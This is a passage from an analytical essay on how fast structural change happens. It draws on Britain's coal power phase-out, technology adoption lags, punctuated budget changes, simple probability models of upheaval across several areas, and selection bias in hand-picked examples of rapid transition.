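Coal went from Britain's largest source of electricity to a minor one in five years, falling from 39% of supply in 2012 to about 7% in 2017 (Mayo, *The UK's journey to a coal power phase-out*, 2024). The last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed at the end of September 2024. The year 2025 was the first full year with no coal generation (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Chapter 5*, 2026).

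The preparation took much longer. Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* describes two stages with a plateau between them. Newly privatised companies built gas plants through the 1990s, and coal fell from 65% of electricity in 1990 to 32% in 2000. For the next twelve years it rose and fell with the price of gas. Meanwhile:

- European air-pollution limits, agreed in 2001 and in force from 2008, let old plants avoid costly upgrades only if they ran for limited hours and closed by the end of 2015
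- in 2009 the government ruled out new coal plants that did not capture their carbon, and the developer of the last serious project, at Kingsnorth in Kent, soon gave up
- a minimum carbon price began in 2013 and made coal dearer than gas from 2015
- guaranteed prices for wind and solar power drew in investors from 2014.

How long the exit took therefore depends on which of these events starts the clock.

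| Clock starts | Event | Years to under 10% | Years to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Coal's share first falls below 90% | 59 | 67 |
| 1990 | Gas begins to replace coal | 26 | 34 |
| 2008 | Tighter pollution limits take effect | 8 | 16 |
| 2012 | The final fall begins | 4 | 12 |
| 2015 | Government announces an end date | 1 | 9 |

Coal's decline accelerated. The odds of a unit of electricity coming from coal halved about every five years in the 1990s, and about every 20 months between 2012 and 2017. A forecaster with only the figures would have missed this. Coal's share was higher in 2012 than in 2000, so a no-change forecast for 2017 was 39% and a trend line gave about 42%. But anyone who read the pollution rules would have known that many plants had to close within three years.

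Even ministers underestimated how quickly coal power would decline. In November 2015 they set 2025 as the date for ending it, but by 2019 coal already supplied only 2% of electricity. They later brought the date forward a year, to 2024. An unexpected fall in electricity use, which dropped 16% between 2012 and 2023, helped speed the decline.

Mayo writes that Britain cut coal power without switching to gas. That is true over the whole period, since gas plants generated about as much in 2023 as in 2012, but not in the year coal fell fastest. Gas output rose from 100 to 143 terawatt-hours between 2015 and 2016, roughly matching that year's drop in coal. British gas plants had produced at least as much in 2000, so companies could make the switch largely with existing plants. Wind and solar grew by 75 terawatt-hours over the eleven years, about half the fall in coal generation.

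A government's deadline doesn't guarantee that a change will happen on time. In 2003 Ontario promised to close its coal plants by 2007, but it finished in 2014, seven years late.

### How long countries wait for a technology

Individual transitions cannot show how often fast change happens. Economists have a broader measure, the adoption lag, or the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average of 45 years. An earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) reported an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any one case. Comin and Hobijn also found that lags had been shrinking for the whole two centuries.

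Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, have extended this work to 31 technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give an average lag of 41 years. Some of their averages by technology are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
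| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Five years is almost never enough when counted from invention. Only one of the 31 technologies, 4G, had an average lag of five years or less. Across all countries and technologies, about one estimate in ten was below seven years.

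Lags have tended to shorten over time, but individual inventions vary widely around the trend. The line that Fink and colleagues fit to their estimates implies a typical lag of about 18 years for something invented in 1954 and about 8 years for something invented in 2026. But of the two 1954 inventions in the table, kidney transplants had an average lag of 14 years and solar power 56. Surgeons could start doing transplants once a few hospitals had learned how, while solar power could not spread widely until panels became cheap. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) attributes the fastest recent spread to digital infrastructure that was already in place worldwide.

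These lags are less certain than they look, because the economists mostly infer a technology's arrival date from the shape of its later growth curve instead of observing it. Some estimates are negative, which would mean that a country adopted 4G before anyone had launched it. The mobile-network figures also count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. And a lag measures only the wait before a technology starts to spread in a country, not the time it then takes to transform anything. For many technologies that a planner can see in 2026, that wait began decades ago.

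### Quiet years and sudden ones

Government policy also changes unevenly. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, with colleagues, studied yearly changes in public budgets. In most years, most programmes' budgets change only slightly. Very large increases and cuts are rare, but they happen far more often than they would if the changes followed a bell curve. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term they took from evolutionary biology.

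Their explanation is that governments can attend to only a few problems at once, so officials leave most policies roughly as they are, even while evidence against them builds up. When a crisis or a new way of seeing the problem puts a policy on the agenda, officials have to make up for years of neglect. British defence spending, which long stayed flat under the ten-year rule and then jumped in 1939, fits this description.

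A hypothetical programme's budget grows by 2% in a normal year, but has a 5% chance each year of doubling instead. The chance of five normal years in a row is 0.95^5, or 77%, and the budget then ends about 10% higher. In the other 23% of cases, it at least doubles. An official who studies the previous five years will probably see only normal ones and forecast growth of 10%. That forecast will be right about three times in four, but far too low the rest of the time.

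The average isn't useful here either, because expected growth over the five years is about 40%, which is impossible under these rules.

### One named change, or any change at all

How likely a dramatic five years is depends on whether one names the change in advance. Take ten areas that matter to a planner, such as energy supply, war or the way people work. Suppose each changes structurally once in 50 years on average, at random and independently of the others. In five years, the expected number of changes in any one area is 5/50, or 0.1. The chance of at least one is

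1 − e^(−0.1) = 9.5%

For all ten areas together the expected number is 1, and the chance of at least one change somewhere is

1 − e^(−1) = 63%

On these figures, both sides of the argument about five-year plans can be right. An expert who predicts no structural change in one area will be right nine times in ten, but a planner who assumes none in any of the ten areas will be wrong more often than not.

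| Average gap between changes in one area | A named area changes | At least one of ten changes | At least one, if the areas change in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 18% | 86% | 63% |
| 50 years | 10% | 63% | 39% |
| 100 years | 5% | 39% | 22% |
| 200 years | 2% | 22% | 12% |

Fifty years is a guess, and it may be too short for some areas. Coal dominated British electricity for about a century before gas displaced it. The assumption that the areas change independently is more doubtful. Eastern Europe's governments fell together because they all relied on Soviet protection, and the pandemic changed work, travel and schooling in the same month. The last column is calculated as if the ten areas formed five pairs, with both members of a pair always changing together. This lowers the chance of at least one change from 63% to 39%. If all ten always changed together, the chance would be 9.5%.

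When areas are linked, the expected number of changes stays at one, but quiet periods become more common and the other periods much worse. In those other periods, a planner who has prepared for one upheaval at a time would face several at once.

The length of the list also matters. With fifty independent areas, the chance of at least one change is over 99%, so "something dramatic will happen within five years" is almost uninformative unless the speaker lists the areas beforehand. An organisation should count only the areas it depends on. With three, the chance is 26%, which is too high for a hospital or an army to ignore, though a firm that can adapt in a few months might reasonably accept it.

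### Examples chosen for their speed

Sovacool looked for fast transitions, so the four of his ten that reached 25% of their market within five years don't show how common such speed is. Grubler and colleagues make this point by citing Everett Rogers, who founded much of the research on how innovations spread and warned that scholars mostly study the successes. China and Indonesia changed how people cook within years, but India ran numerous programmes with the same aim and had seen no comparable change by 2016.

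The objection also applies to the eight cases at the start of this section. People remember 1989 because it was astonishing, and the forecast of a thousand reactors because it was so wrong. The cases leave out trends that continued as expected. The objection applies partly to the adoption lags too, because Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that had spread widely in both rich and poor countries. Their data exclude inventions that never caught on, which have no lag to measure.

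Hand-picked examples show that fast change is possible, but they overstate the link between visible trends and structural change. After an upheaval, historians can nearly always find a trend that pointed to it. Far fewer people count the equally visible trends that led to no upheaval.

As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 five-year periods contain a structural change, and that people could see a relevant trend beforehand in 90 of those 100 but also in 360 of the other 900. A trend was then visible before 90% of the changes, but only 90 of the 450 periods with a visible trend, or 20%, contained a change. A planner who expected a change whenever a trend was visible would be wrong 80% of the time, even though seeing a trend doubles the chance of a change from 10% to 20%.

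We therefore need to know how common false alarms are, but hardly anyone has measured this. A forecaster could do so by writing down, with a date, every trend that looks capable of changing an industry, and checking the whole list five years later.

### Sudden only to those who were not watching

Andy Hines, a professional futurist, argues in a blog post that change seems fast only to people who haven't been looking. He took part in a project on self-driving cars in the early 1990s, wrote a report on what became 3D printing in the mid-1990s, often wrote about AI in the same decade, and covered global pandemics in a book published in 1996. He says anyone watching for future developments would have seen all four coming at least thirty years ago.

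Hines is right that the first signs usually come early, as the table of cases shows, but thirty years covers six five-year plans. A taxi company that heard about self-driving cars in 1992 could have left them out of its next five plans without losing business. In 2019, an office landlord could know that a pandemic would come one day without knowing to expect empty floors the following spring. Hines also admits that many of the ideas futurists track never arrive, but all four of his examples did.

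His promise that people who do this homework "will not be surprised" is too strong. The speed of the 1989 revolution surprised even the East Germans who said they had expected a revolution.

A change is much easier to foresee when it has to pass through slow, public steps. France announced a huge nuclear programme in 1974 and began work on three plants immediately. Nuclear power supplied 10% of French electricity in 1978 and almost 40% in 1982. A planner in 1978 could have seen this rise coming by counting the reactors under construction, though it would have looked sudden to anyone who followed only the percentages.
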